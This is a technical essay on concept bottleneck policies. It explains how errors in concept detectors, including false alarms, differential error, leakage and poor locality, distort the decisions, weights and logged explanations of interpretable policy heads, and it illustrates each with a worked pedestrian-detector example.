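# How errors in learned concept detectors distort interpretable policies and their explanations

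## Policies that decide from detected concepts

In robotics and machine learning, a policy is a procedure that takes in an observation and returns an action. Most policies that work from camera images are neural networks, and nobody can tell from the millions of numbers inside such a network why it chose an action, such as braking a car. One remedy is to split the policy into two parts. A neural network first labels the situation with concepts, which are properties a person can name and check, such as "pedestrian present" or "door open". A much simpler model, such as a short list of rules or a weighted sum, then picks the action from those labels alone. Anyone can read the simpler model, but the labelling network is still opaque, and some of its labels are wrong. Wrong labels can affect the actions, the reasons given for them and the judgement of the people who check them. These effects are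 partly a problem for machine learning and partly one for statistics, which has dealt with badly measured variables for much longer.

### The detector and the head

Call the labelling network the concept detector, g, and the readable model the policy head, f. In a situation s the detector produces detected concepts W = g(s), and the head turns them into an action, so the whole policy is

π(s) = f(g(s)).

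C denotes the true concept, meaning what is actually the case in the situation. A good detector makes W equal to C most of the time. The head, which is the readable part of the policy, has access to neither C nor the image, so it cannot recover information that the detector drops or garbles.

The current form of the design comes from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020). The bottleneck is a narrow layer of concepts that all information must pass through. Simpler versions had been used to recognise faces and animals since at least 2009, but had become less popular than networks trained to go straight from pixels to answers. Koh and colleagues showed that the difference in accuracy could be small. On knee x-rays, where the model grades arthritis from ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs, their best bottleneck models had a typical error of 0.42 on a scale from 0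 to 3, against 0.44 for an ordinary network. On photographs of 200 bird species, the best bottleneck model got 20% of the species wrong, against 17.5% for an ordinary network. Unlike an ordinary network, a bottleneck model lets a person inspect the concept labels, correct a wrong one and run the head again.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy by trial and error from the rewards its actions bring. Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained teams of robots to play tag using policies that had to predict concepts such as "opponent within range" before choosing a move. They distinguished "hard" models, in which all information passes through the concepts, from "soft" models, which also have an unlabelled channel. A list of concepts can account for the whole decision only in a hard model. *Driving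 through the Concept Gridlock* (2023) applied the concept bottleneck to vehicle control. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptTree*, use it to choose the next skill for a robot arm that heats bread or brews coffee. Their policy learns from expert demonstrations instead of rewards.

Some heads are not readable, such as the small neural network that Koh and colleagues used for the x-rays. But Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 papers on these models in *What's in the Bottle* and found that linear heads are by far the most common. They also found that the concept labels used for training increasingly come from language models and vision-language models (networks trained on images and text together) instead of human annotators.

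### A pedestrian detector over 1,000 frames

Suppose a driving policy uses one concept, "pedestrian present", and pedestrians appear in 20% of camera frames (the concept's prevalence). The detector reports a pedestrian in 90% of the frames that contain one (its sensitivity) and reports "absent" in 90% of the frames without one (its specificity). In 1,000 frames, it detects a pedestrian in 180 of the 200 frames that contain one. It reports "absent" in 720 of the other 800 and raises a false alarm in the remaining 80.

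| | Pedestrian there (C = 1) | No pedestrian (C = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector reports "present" (W = 1) | 180 | 80 | 260 |
| Detector reports "absent" (W = 0) | 20 | 720 | 740 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity and specificity are read down the columns and measure how often the detector is correct for a given true state. The head acts on the detector's report, so the relevant measure is how often each report is correct, which is read along the rows. Of the 260 reports of a pedestrian, 180 are correct, so the positive predictive value (PPV) is 180/260, or 0.69. Of the 740 reports of an empty road, 720 are correct, so the negative predictive value (NPV) is 720/740, or 0.97. The detector is right in nine frames out of ten, but almost a third of its pedestrian reports are wrong because there are four times as many empty frames as frames with a pedestrian.

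Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, give the general formulas for medical tests, and they carry over unchanged:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

NPV = (specificity × (1 − prevalence)) / ((1 − sensitivity) × prevalence + specificity × (1 − prevalence))

PPV and NPV both depend on prevalence. On a road where only 2% of frames contain a pedestrian, the same detector will find 18 of the 20 pedestrian frames in every thousand and raise 98 false alarms. The PPV drops to 0.16 and the NPV rises above 0.99, though the detector hasn't changed. Monaghan and colleagues treat sensitivity and specificity as stable properties of a test, but warn that in practice they can shift between populations too.

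The table also determines how well the head can tell situations apart. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) considers two situations that differ in some concept and a detector that is right about it with probability δ, independently each time. The two situations get different labels with probability δ² + (1 − δ)², because the detector must be either right about both or wrong about both. For δ = 0.9 that is 0.82, including 0.01 for the case where both labels are wrong. In the other 18% of cases, a frame with a pedestrian and a frame without one reach the head as identical inputs, so no rule can make the car brake for one and drive on for the other.

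### Three ways to train the pair

Koh and colleagues describe three ways to train the detector and the head. The choice determines whether the head's training inputs include the detector's mistakes. Here aᵢ is the right action in training situation i, L is the penalty for a wrong action, and K is the penalty for wrong concepts.

- Independent: choose f to minimise Σ L(f(Cᵢ), aᵢ), and train g separately to predict C.
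- Sequential: train g first and freeze it, then choose f to minimise Σ L(f(g(sᵢ)), aᵢ).
- Joint: choose f and g together to minimise Σ [L(f(g(sᵢ)), aᵢ) + λ K(g(sᵢ), Cᵢ)].

Suppose the training data come from a driver who brakes exactly when there is a pedestrian. An independent head trains on the bottom row of the table, which has 200 frames with a pedestrian and 800 without, and it learns the driver's rule perfectly. On the road, it receives W instead of C, so its input is "present" in 260 frames per thousand instead of 200. Nothing in its training showed that some of these are false alarms.

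A sequential head learns from the right-hand column, where 260 frames are marked "present" and the driver drove on in 80 of them. It learns that braking was right after 69% of the "present" reports and 3% of the "absent" ones. If it can only brake or not brake, and both mistakes count the same, it ends up with the same rule as the independent head, since 69% is more than half. On the road with 2% prevalence, only 16% of the "present" reports are correct, so the head that makes the fewest mistakes ignores the detector and never brakes. The remedy is to count a missed pedestrian as far worse than a needless stop, which changes L but not the detector. The formula also omits a practical problem that arises if the head learns from the same frames that trained the detector. Networks do better on examples they have already seen, so the head will give the reports more weight than their accuracy on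 new roads justifies.

Joint training can change which errors the detector makes, because it rewards the detector both for detecting pedestrians correctly and for helping the head choose well. The detector might therefore drift towards reporting "present" at red lights, where braking is also correct. The number λ sets how strongly training resists this drift. As λ approaches zero, the concepts lose their meaning and the model becomes an ordinary network, while a very large λ makes joint training approach sequential training. Koh and colleagues saw the drift in an x-ray model with λ = 0.01, whose error rose slightly when they replaced its detected concepts with the true ones. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that a component that predicts a concept well may still carry other information, a related worry called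 leakage.

The choice between independent and sequential training made little difference in the experiments of Koh and colleagues. On x-rays, the independent model had an error of 0.435 and the sequential model 0.418, but their ranges across repeated runs overlapped. On birds, both were wrong about 24% of the time. However, the bird detectors erred on only about 3% of attributes, so the independent head received few of the detector errors that were missing from its training. When the experimenters replaced all ten x-ray concepts with their true values, the independent model did best, as one would expect, since its head had learned from true values.

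Policies for robots and games use all of these arrangements, often mixed. Zabounidis and colleagues trained the detector and the head jointly. In reinforcement learning, *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) alternates between training the two parts, freezing the detector while the head learns. Wen and colleagues worked sequentially, fitting a decision tree to the output of a finished detector, but they had also rewarded that detector during training for being useful in choosing skills. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) is close to the independent arrangement. It builds decision trees for Atari games from object positions read almost without error from the game's memory, and it mentions earlier work in which performance fell when a learned object detector took over at test time. Knab and colleagues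 found no dominant arrangement in the literature.

### What a readable head leaves open

Suppose the driving policy follows the rule "brake if a pedestrian is present, otherwise drive on" and logs the reason for every action. The log matches the policy's computation in all 1,000 frames, but it is wrong about the street in 100 of them.

Detection errors can make decisions worse than they would be with perfect detection, make the stated reasons false, and mislead an overseer, someone who reads the rule and the log to judge the policy. Each of these effects can occur without the others. If the car faces a red light in one of the 80 false-alarm frames, braking is right but the logged reason is false. An overseer who counts the log entries would conclude that pedestrians were present in 26% of frames, when the true figure is 20%, even if no decision did harm.

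We can't answer these questions by reading the head f, because f is a function of the detected concepts W and the questions are about the true concepts C. The clearest case is an independent head, which is trained on true concept labels and so has the same rule whether the detector catches 90% of pedestrians or 50%.

For the decisions, what counts is the detector and the task together. In a version of CartPole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a cart, Raman and colleagues found that detectors with 85% accuracy held the score to 43 out of 100, while 95% accuracy with three concepts allowed 77. In a simple grid world 95% accuracy was enough for a score of 93; in the video game Pong it was not enough for a near-optimal one. (Their heads were small neural networks and not rules, but a rule would have had the same inputs to work with.)

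Wen and colleagues give an example of a policy acting for a wrong reason. Their robot had already put the bread in the microwave and should have closed the door next, but its decision tree selected "open microwave". The tree's path was easy to read. The value for "bread inside microwave" was 0.555, below the tree's threshold of 0.578, so the tree took the branch for bread that is still outside. Setting the value to 1 by hand produced the right action. Wen and colleagues correctly describe the value as an underestimate, but 0.555 on a scale from 0 to 1 is closer to "inside" than to "outside", and a threshold of 0.5 would have led to the correct branch. The mistake therefore comes from the detector and the learned threshold together, and a person reading the printed path would notice it only by also looking at the microwave.

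Overseers have a harder task because they usually want to know what influences the policy's decisions in general. The sequential head brakes 69% of the time after "present" and 3% after "absent". A perfect detector, combined with a driver who brakes for only 69% of pedestrians and occasionally when there is none, would produce exactly the same head. An overseer therefore can't tell from f alone whether the policy learned from a careful driver through a faulty detector or from a reckless driver through a perfect one.

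With many concepts, errors can also shift weight from one concept to another. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, randomly flipped a share of the concept labels in the bird data before training and then examined the linear head. For one species of sparrow, flipping 20% of labels left the ranking of the most important concepts largely intact. At 40%, the informative concepts lost most of their weight and irrelevant ones gained it, but the model's accuracy had also fallen from 74% to 4%, which was enough to reveal the failure without reading the weights. The 20% model is harder for an overseer to judge from its weights, because its ranking of concepts looks sensible even though it gets half the birds wrong.

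The strongest example in favor of readable heads comes from Delfosse and colleagues, whose decision tree for Pong relied on the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. The paddle follows the ball so closely that their positions correlate above 99%. This habit had gone unnoticed in ordinary networks, whose importance maps highlighted the ball and both paddles. When the experimenters made the opponent invisible, scores fell to the level of random play. An overseer could learn something true and useful from the readable head because the positions came almost error-free from the game's memory, so "opponent's paddle" in the tree really meant the opponent's paddle. They did test noisy detection, with 5% of objects missed and positions off by a few pixels, but only on agents with neural-network heads, not on the trees. They guess that the agent preferred the paddle because the ball flickers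 on the screen, which makes it the less reliable of two nearly equivalent signals. If so, the tree's choice reflects how well each object could be measured at least as much as how much it matters to the game.

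## What errors concept detectors make

The pedestrian detector makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 frames, of which 20 are misses and 80 are false alarms. A detector that misses half the pedestrians but never raises a false alarm also makes 100 mistakes, and so does one that finds every pedestrian but raises 100 false alarms. All three are 90% accurate, but the one that misses half the pedestrians would be unsuitable for a car. Accuracy can also be misleading when the concept is rare. On the road with 2% prevalence, a broken detector that always outputs "absent" is 98% accurate, while the original detector is 90% accurate. For this reason, *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Barbiero and colleagues, 2026) measures detectors by AUC, the chance that a random frame with the concept gets a higher score than a random frame without it. Guessing at random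 would give an AUC of 0.5.

Sensitivity and specificity distinguish those detectors, but they don't show which frames the errors occur in, and much of the damage depends on that. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, reviewed 48 studies that used text classifiers as measuring instruments. Of these, 85% reported figures such as precision and recall, but only one corrected its results for the classifier's errors. TeBlunthuis and colleagues argue that such figures can't show whether the errors have biased a result.

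### Errors that depend on the right action

Suppose the driver who supplies the training data also brakes for red lights. Of the 1,000 frames, 200 contain a pedestrian, 200 show a red light and no pedestrian, and 600 show open road. The driver brakes in the first two groups. If the detector's 80 false alarms are spread evenly over the frames without a pedestrian, 20 occur at red lights and 60 on open road. But if the network has learned to associate pedestrians with traffic lights, 65 might occur at red lights and only 15 on open road. Sensitivity and specificity are 0.9 in both cases, but with this second detector, the "red-light detector", a false alarm is a good sign that the driver will brake.

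Statisticians call an error non-differential if the report adds no information about the outcome for someone who already knows the true concept. Here the outcome is the right action, A, so the condition is

P(W = 1 | C = c, A = a) = P(W = 1 | C = c) for every c and a.

A detector's error is differential if its sensitivity or specificity depends on the outcome, a condition that *Validation Study Methods for Estimating Odds Ratio* states for medical data. When false alarms are spread evenly, their rate in frames without a pedestrian is 10% whether or not the driver brakes. For the red-light detector, the rate in those frames is 32.5% when the driver brakes and 2.5% when the driver doesn't.

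| Detector | Driver brakes after "present" | Driver brakes after "absent" | The rule "brake if present" is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 25% | 80% |
| False alarms spread evenly | 77% | 27% | 74% |
| False alarms mostly at red lights | 94% | 21% | 83% |

The rule does better with the red-light detector than with a perfect one, because 65 of the detector's mistakes stop the car at red lights. A policy's good decisions are therefore weak evidence that its concept detectors are accurate.

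Whether an error is differential also depends on the list of concepts. If the head also received the true value of "red light", the two true concepts together would determine when the driver brakes, and the pedestrian detector's output would add no information. Its error would then be non-differential, even though the detector hadn't changed.

Differential error can be hard to spot in scores. *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* notes that both the average and the spread of the errors may depend on the outcome. A pedestrian score could be right on average both at red lights and on open road, but much noisier at red lights.

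### Hard labels and calibrated scores

Errors can also be classical or Berkson. In classical error, the report equals the truth plus noise, W = C + U, where U averages zero whatever the truth is. In Berkson error, the truth equals the report plus noise, C = W + U, where U averages zero whatever the report is. A bathroom scale whose readings scatter around the right weight has classical error. Berkson error arises when researchers assign every worker in a group the group's average exposure to a chemical, because each worker's true exposure varies around that average. Classical error biases the weights of a fitted model, while Berkson error often doesn't bias the weights of a linear model.

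The two kinds also differ in how much the report varies, as *Bayesian analysis of measurement error models using INLA* (2013) sets out:

- Classical: Var(W) = Var(C) + Var(U), so the report varies more than the truth.
- Berkson: Var(C) = Var(W) + Var(U), so the report varies less than the truth.

A detector has Berkson error if its score S is calibrated, meaning that, for example, 70% of the frames with a score of 0.7 contain a pedestrian. The average of C given S is then S, which is the Berkson condition. TeBlunthuis and colleagues, however, find it hard to imagine a classifier with Berkson error, because its predictions would have to vary less than the labels it learned from.

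Both views are right, but about different outputs. Take the hard label first. If "present" and "absent" count as 1 and 0, Berkson error would require every "present" to be correct and every "absent" too, so only a perfect detector qualifies. TeBlunthuis and colleagues therefore reach the correct conclusion for hard labels, though their argument from variance doesn't quite establish it. The detector that misses half the pedestrians and raises no false alarms has a variance of 0.09, well below the truth's 0.16, and its error still isn't Berkson. (Nor is the error of a hard label strictly classical. A label of 1 can only be wrong by being too high and a label of 0 by being too low, so the noise can't average zero for each true value.)

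Replacing each "present" from the example detector with its PPV, 0.69, and each "absent" with 1 − NPV, 0.03, gives a new score with a variance of 0.085. The truth scatters around this score with a variance of 0.075, and the two add up to 0.160, the variance of the truth. The replacement doesn't improve the detector or add information, but it makes the error Berkson. *Issues in Implementing Regression Calibration Analyses* (2022) makes the general point that a raw measurement usually lacks Berkson error, but the expected truth given that measurement has it. Strict definitions also require U to be independent of the report. For a yes-or-no concept, only the average of U is unrelated to the score, because the variance of U is S(1 − S).

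The conversion uses Bayes' theorem, as *A Bayesian Spatial Berkson error approach to estimate small area opioid mortality* (2023) shows, so it needs the prevalence. On the road with 2% prevalence, the right value for "present" is 0.16. If a car used the busier road's value of 0.69 there, its score would be far too high, and the error would no longer be Berkson error.

### Shared errors and new populations

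Add a second concept, "cyclist present", whose detector also has a sensitivity of 0.9. The errors of the two detectors are independent if

P(W₁, W₂ | C₁, C₂) = P(W₁ | C₁) × P(W₂ | C₂).

If a pedestrian detector and a cyclist detector each miss 10% of the time and their errors are independent, they both miss in 1% of frames that contain both a pedestrian and a cyclist. If low sun shining into the camera causes every miss, they both miss in 10% of these frames. A rule that brakes for either concept then fails ten times as often, even though each detector's miss rate is the same. Epidemiologists face the same problem with radiation doses, and *Shared Dosimetry Error in Epidemiological Dose-Response Analyses* treats errors shared by many people's estimates separately from independent ones.

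Errors can also change with the population, meaning the range of situations in which the policy runs. They are stable if P(W | C) is the same in every population. Suppose the detector finds 95% of pedestrians by day and 70% at night. If 80% of the pedestrian frames come from daytime, its overall sensitivity is 90%, but its sensitivity in a car that only drives at night is 70%. TeBlunthuis and colleagues warn that classifiers tend to make systematic errors when moved to a new context. Their example is Perspective, a toxic comment detector that was built for social media and does much worse on news.

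### Leakage

Leakage is information about the task in a detector's output that goes beyond the named concept. A soft score can carry a lot of it. For example, a pedestrian detector might give 0.95 to frames with a pedestrian, 0.30 to frames with a red light but no pedestrian, and 0.02 to open road. With a threshold of 0.5, its labels are all correct, and its AUC is 1. But a head that brakes whenever the score exceeds 0.2 also stops at every red light, using a number labelled "pedestrian". Joint training rewards this leakage. A hard label can carry less information, but it can leak too, as the red-light detector shows.

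Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as the conditional mutual information

I(A; W | C) = H(A | C) − H(A | W, C),

where H is entropy, the remaining uncertainty about the action in bits. To estimate it, they train one classifier to predict the outcome from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true and detected concepts together, and compare their losses. In synthetic data with a known amount of leakage, the estimates fell as the experimenters planted less of it. A few came out negative, which is impossible for the true quantity, so small values need care.

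This quantity is zero exactly when the detected concepts add no information about the action once the true concepts are known, which is also the definition of non-differential error. Leakage in this sense therefore measures differential error in bits. This is an inference from comparing the two definitions, not a claim that Makonnen and colleagues make. If it holds, a statistical correction that assumes non-differential error isn't valid for a leaky detector. In the example, leakage is 0 when the false alarms are spread evenly and 0.09 bits per frame for the red-light detector.

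Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, use a different measure, the concepts-task leakage score. For concept i it is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(Wᵢ; A) − I(Cᵢ; A)] / H(A)),

the extra information that the detected concept carries about the task compared with the true one. A companion score, ICL, does the same for pairs of concepts. On a synthetic set of 3D shapes, Parisini and colleagues compared two models that both identified every concept and every answer correctly. When they replaced all detected concepts with the true values, one model lost nothing, while the other ended up 67 percentage points below a head trained on true concepts. The leakage scores told the models apart where accuracy couldn't. Across six datasets, the correlation between CTL and this kind of loss ranged from 0.54 to 0.84.

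However, CTL can miss leakage because it subtracts the information the detector has lost from the information it has leaked. The red-light detector's CTL is only 0.02. If 40 of its 80 false alarms came at red lights instead of 65, I(A; W | C) would still be positive, at 0.02 bits, but CTL would be 0. Parisini and colleagues interpret a negative difference as a sign of poor concept learning rather than leakage, but a detector can have both problems.

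They also hold that models with hard labels and independent training have no leakage by construction, but Makonnen and colleagues cite earlier work in which hard labels leaked, though less than soft ones. The two sides disagree mostly because they look at different parts of the policy. In independent training, neither part learns to use the detector's errors. The errors may still happen to coincide with red lights, and a sequential head fitted to the same hard labels would learn to rely on that overlap.

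Parisini and colleagues traced leakage to several causes. Leakage rises when λ, the weight on correct concepts in joint training, is small. Raising λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it. Leakage also rises when a concept's score can hold more than a yes or no. Removing about a third of the concepts increased leakage in eight of nine comparisons, as the example of the missing red light would suggest. Using a linear head on a nonlinear task increased it in seven of nine, which is a problem for interpretable policies because people build them to have a simple head.

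The meaning of a CTL score depends on the model's architecture. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a CTL of 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck and about 0.1 for two designs that use richer representations of each concept. A fourth design scored 0.002, but only because it bypasses its concepts and predicts the answer from the image.

Some recent methods try to remove leakage during training. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a penalty on the square of the difference inside CTL. The penalty has the same weakness as the score, so it would be close to zero for a detector with 62 of its 80 false alarms at red lights. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) limits how much information passes from image to concepts and reports large reductions in two older leakage scores, even with many concepts removed. But Parisini and colleagues found that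 both scores are well above zero for hard models that shouldn't leak at all, so the reductions are weak evidence that leakage fell.

In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, and that a model without leakage must then give up accuracy. He considers leakage benign if the model still responds properly when a person corrects its concepts. The table above supports the point about accuracy, since the red-light detector leads to better decisions than a perfect one. Whether the model's stated reasons can be trusted is a harder question. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model with an incomplete list can fully explain its predictions, leaky or not. That is true, but a log that records 65 red lights as pedestrians is wrong as well as incomplete.

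### Reading the wrong part of the image

A detector can be accurate without relying on the part of the image that contains the concept. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) tested for this in bird photographs by blacking out the relevant body part and, separately, unrelated ones. Hiding the relevant part changed the concept score by 0.113 on average, and hiding an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. The gap was wider on everyday scenes, at 0.144 for relevant parts and 0.095 for unrelated ones. In one bird photograph, the detector still gave the tail colour after they covered the tail, presumably by inferring it from the head and body.

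In simpler images, each with a triangle or a square at several positions, the shapes were independent of one another, so there was no shortcut to learn. All detectors reached perfect accuracy, but when Raman and colleagues searched for the most damaging change outside the relevant region, the changes they found shifted the score by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in networks with seven layers. These worst-case figures overstate how much the detectors normally rely on the wrong region. When the experimenters instead covered shapes in the same images, the seven-layer detector's score moved by 0.5 for the relevant shape and 0.05 for the others. The bird result is more worrying because it did not depend on a search for the most damaging change.

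Correlated concepts make this behaviour easy to learn. Raman and colleagues prove that if s clues from other concepts each predict a concept with probability at least 1 − α, and each clue is available with probability at least β, then some detector can reach an error of at most α + (1 − β)ˢ from those clues alone. With five clues, α = 0.05 and β = 0.5, this bound is about 8%. A detector could therefore beat the running example's 90% accuracy without using any direct evidence of a pedestrian. Training on more varied combinations of concepts helped in their experiments.

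Poor locality can produce most of the errors described so far, though it is distinct from leakage. A detector that infers pedestrians from zebra crossings will raise false alarms at empty crossings, where drivers may slow down anyway, so its error is differential. If the cyclist detector also relies on crossings, the two detectors will share errors. Both will be less accurate in a town where people often cross the road away from zebra crossings.

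### Labels from vision-language models

Debole and colleagues checked concept labels from three vision-language models against reference annotations for three image sets. CLIP scores how well an image matches a text, Grounding DINO finds objects that fit a description, and LLaVA answers questions about images. The table gives precision (PPV), then recall (sensitivity), both averaged over concepts.

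| Labelling model | Rendered 3D shapes | Celebrity faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

The pedestrian detector's scores, 0.69 and 0.90, are better than every entry in the first two columns. A labelling model can do well on one kind of image and badly on another. Grounding DINO is excellent on birds but poor on simple coloured shapes, probably because rendered scenes look unlike its training data. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, and Debole and colleagues left out larger ones because of their cost, so newer models may well do better.

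Policies trained on such labels can perform their task well while detecting concepts poorly. On the shapes, one model that learned from CLIP scores recognised the target object almost as well as a model with expert labels, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.96 against 0.99. Its concept AUC, however, was 0.31 against 0.99. Taken literally, an AUC below 0.5 is worse than chance, so the gap between the models is safer to rely on than the 0.31 itself. Across 75 trained models, a higher concept AUC went with less mixing of concepts but not with less leakage. Even the expert-labelled model for faces leaked noticeably, scoring 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. Leakage and task performance rose together, as one would expect if some of the performance comes from leakage.

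### Training on wrong labels

Human labels also contain errors, and routine steps in training can add more, for instance when random cropping removes the relevant part of a picture. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (Penaloza, Zhang et al., 2025) proposes concept preference optimization, a training method that assumes only that the given label is better than the detector's own guess. For each concept, the method draws a guess at random according to the detector's current probabilities. The detector takes an ordinary training step towards the given label only if the guess differs from it. If the given label has probability p under the detector, the usual loss moves the detector towards that label with strength 1 − p, and concept preference optimization does so with an average strength of (1 − p)².

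Penaloza and colleagues prove that wrong labels disturb this smaller push less than they disturb the usual one. The proof shows little about robustness, because the same result would hold if every training step were halved. The new method can even give wrong labels more weight relative to correct ones than the usual loss does. If the detector gives a wrong label a probability of 0.1 and a correct one 0.9, the usual loss pushes 9 times as hard towards the wrong label as towards the correct one, and the new method pushes 81 times as hard.

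The case for the method therefore depends on its experiments, which are good. On birds with the original labels, the method raised task accuracy from 75.3% to 80.0% and concept AUC from 0.937 to 0.952. When the experimenters flipped labels more often where the annotators had been less confident, accuracy was 79.3%, against 73.3% with the usual loss. The method also held up better when they flipped 10% to 40% of labels at random. On celebrity faces with the original labels, task accuracy rose slightly but concept AUC fell from 0.873 to 0.857.

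Anyone who wants to use the new method's scores as probabilities would have to recalibrate them. If annotators mark a pedestrian in 90% of frames that look alike to the detector, the usual loss leads to a score of 0.9, while the new method leads to 0.75 by the formula above. Less extreme scores are sometimes preferable. For a bird hidden behind a block, the new method gave "white underparts" a score of 0.53, while the usual loss gave a confident 0.01. The artificial label errors in these tests also didn't depend on the correct answer, so the results don't establish that the method works for differential errors like those of the red-light detector.

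## How errors change the weights and rules a policy learns

Detector errors change a head's weights only when the head learns from detected concepts, as sequential and joint heads do. The effect is easiest to work out for a sequential linear head fitted by least squares, which chooses the weights that minimize the total squared prediction error.

### One concept

Let A be 1 when the driver brakes and 0 otherwise, and suppose the chance of braking depends on the true concept as

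E[A | C] = α + βC.

The true weight β is the amount by which a pedestrian raises the chance of braking. The head has only W to work with. If the detector's error is non-differential, W adds nothing about A for someone who knows C, so

E[A | W] = α + β × P(C = 1 | W).

After a "present" report, P(C = 1 | W) is the PPV, and after an "absent" report it is 1 − NPV. The fitted weight is the difference between the average action after "present" and the average action after "absent":

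β × PPV − β × (1 − NPV) = β × (PPV + NPV − 1).

The learned weight is the true weight multiplied by PPV + NPV − 1, the attenuation factor. For the pedestrian detector, this factor is 0.692 + 0.973 − 1, or 0.67. If a driver brakes for every pedestrian and for nothing else, the true weight is 1, but the head learns a weight of 0.67.

The factor changes with prevalence because PPV and NPV do. With the same driver and detector, the weight is 0.80 on a road where half the frames contain a pedestrian and 0.15 on a quiet road where 2% do. Someone comparing the two heads might wrongly conclude that drivers on the quiet road hardly care about pedestrians.

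The smaller weight is the best linear response to a detector output that is often wrong. It misleads only if someone reads it as the driver's response to real pedestrians.

Random error in the recorded action does much less harm than random error in the concept. Suppose A is brake pressure and the sensor adds noise unrelated to anything else. The blog post *simulation to understand measurement error in regression* (2024) points out that this noise adds to the variation in braking that the model already leaves unexplained, so the weight stays right on average. Noise in the concept spreads out the inputs without changing the actions, which flattens the slope. Random error in the action does shrink the weight when the action is yes-or-no. For example, flipping 10% of the recorded "brake" and "drive on" labels at random multiplies the weight by 0.8.

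Many heads are logistic regressions, whose weights act on the log-odds of an action instead of its probability. According to *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation*, the attenuation factor is only an approximation for these heads, but a good one when the effect is modest or the error is small. In the running example, if the driver brakes in 55% of frames with a pedestrian and 45% of those without, the fitted logistic weight is 66% of the true one, almost the same as the linear factor. If the rates are 90% and 10%, it is only 59%. If the driver brakes whenever there is a pedestrian and never otherwise, the true logistic weight is infinite and the fitted one is 4.4.

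These results assume non-differential error. For the driver who also brakes at red lights, a perfect pedestrian detector would get a weight of 0.75. If the false alarms are spread evenly, the weight falls to 0.50, which is 0.75 × 0.67, as the formula predicts. If 65 of the 80 false alarms occur at red lights, the weight is 0.73, so the detector's errors barely change it. If all 80 occur at red lights, the weight is 0.81, which is larger than the true weight.

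### Several concepts

Most policies use many concepts, and then the error in one affects the weights of the others. Write the true relation as A = α + β₁C₁ + … + βₖCₖ + ε, where ε is the part of the action that the concepts leave unexplained. With plenty of data, least squares on the detected concepts gives the weights

b = Cov(W,W)⁻¹ Cov(W,A).

Here Cov(W,W) is the table of variances and covariances among the detected concepts. If the errors are non-differential, W is uncorrelated with ε, so Cov(W,A) equals Cov(W,C)β and

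b = Cov(W,W)⁻¹ Cov(W,C) β.

With a single concept this reduces to Cov(W,C)/Var(W), which for the pedestrian detector is 0.128/0.192, or 0.67 again.

Now take two concept scores, each scaled so that the true concept has a variance of 1. Their correlation is 0.6. Only C₁ affects the action, so the true weights are 1 and 0. The detector reads C₂ perfectly but C₁ with a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variance in its reports comes from the true concept. The variance of W₁ is then 1/0.7, or 1.43, and the covariances of the two reports with the action are 1 and 0.6. Solving the two equations gives

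b₁ = (1 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.6) / (1.43 × 1 − 0.6²) = 0.64/1.07 = 0.60

b₂ = (1.43 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 1) / (1.43 × 1 − 0.6²) = 0.26/1.07 = 0.24.

C₂ has no effect on the action but receives a weight of 0.24. Statisticians call this residual confounding. The head receives only a noisy estimate of C₁, which captures part of C₁'s effect, and some of the rest is attributed to C₂ because the two concepts are correlated. The noise alone would have reduced C₁'s weight to 0.70, and including C₂ reduces it further.

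Abel (2018), in *Classical Measurement Error with Several Regressors*, calls the movement "weight shifting" and derives it for any number of concepts. When C₁ is the only badly measured concept of two, the weights are

b₁ = (1 − w)β₁ and b₂ = β₂ + wρβ₁, with w = (1 − r)/(1 − rρ²),

where r is the reliability of the report and ρ the correlation between the true concepts. In the example w is 0.40. The head in effect replaces 40% of C₁ with the best guess at C₁ that C₂ allows, and that guess is 0.6 times C₂. As r falls towards zero, C₂ ends up with a weight of 0.6, exactly what it would get if C₁ were missing from the list. Yu, Zoh and colleagues (2024), in *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research*, make the same point with a random number generator: nobody would expect to remove a bias by controlling for its output, and a very noisy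 measurement is not much better.

Improving a detector can make the false weight larger. If the detector for C₂, the irrelevant concept, also had a reliability of 0.7, the weights on C₁ and C₂ would be 0.64 and 0.15. Making that detector perfect changes them to 0.60 and 0.24, both further from their true values. Engineers who fix whichever detector is easiest to fix may therefore make the head's weights less faithful, even as its predictions improve.

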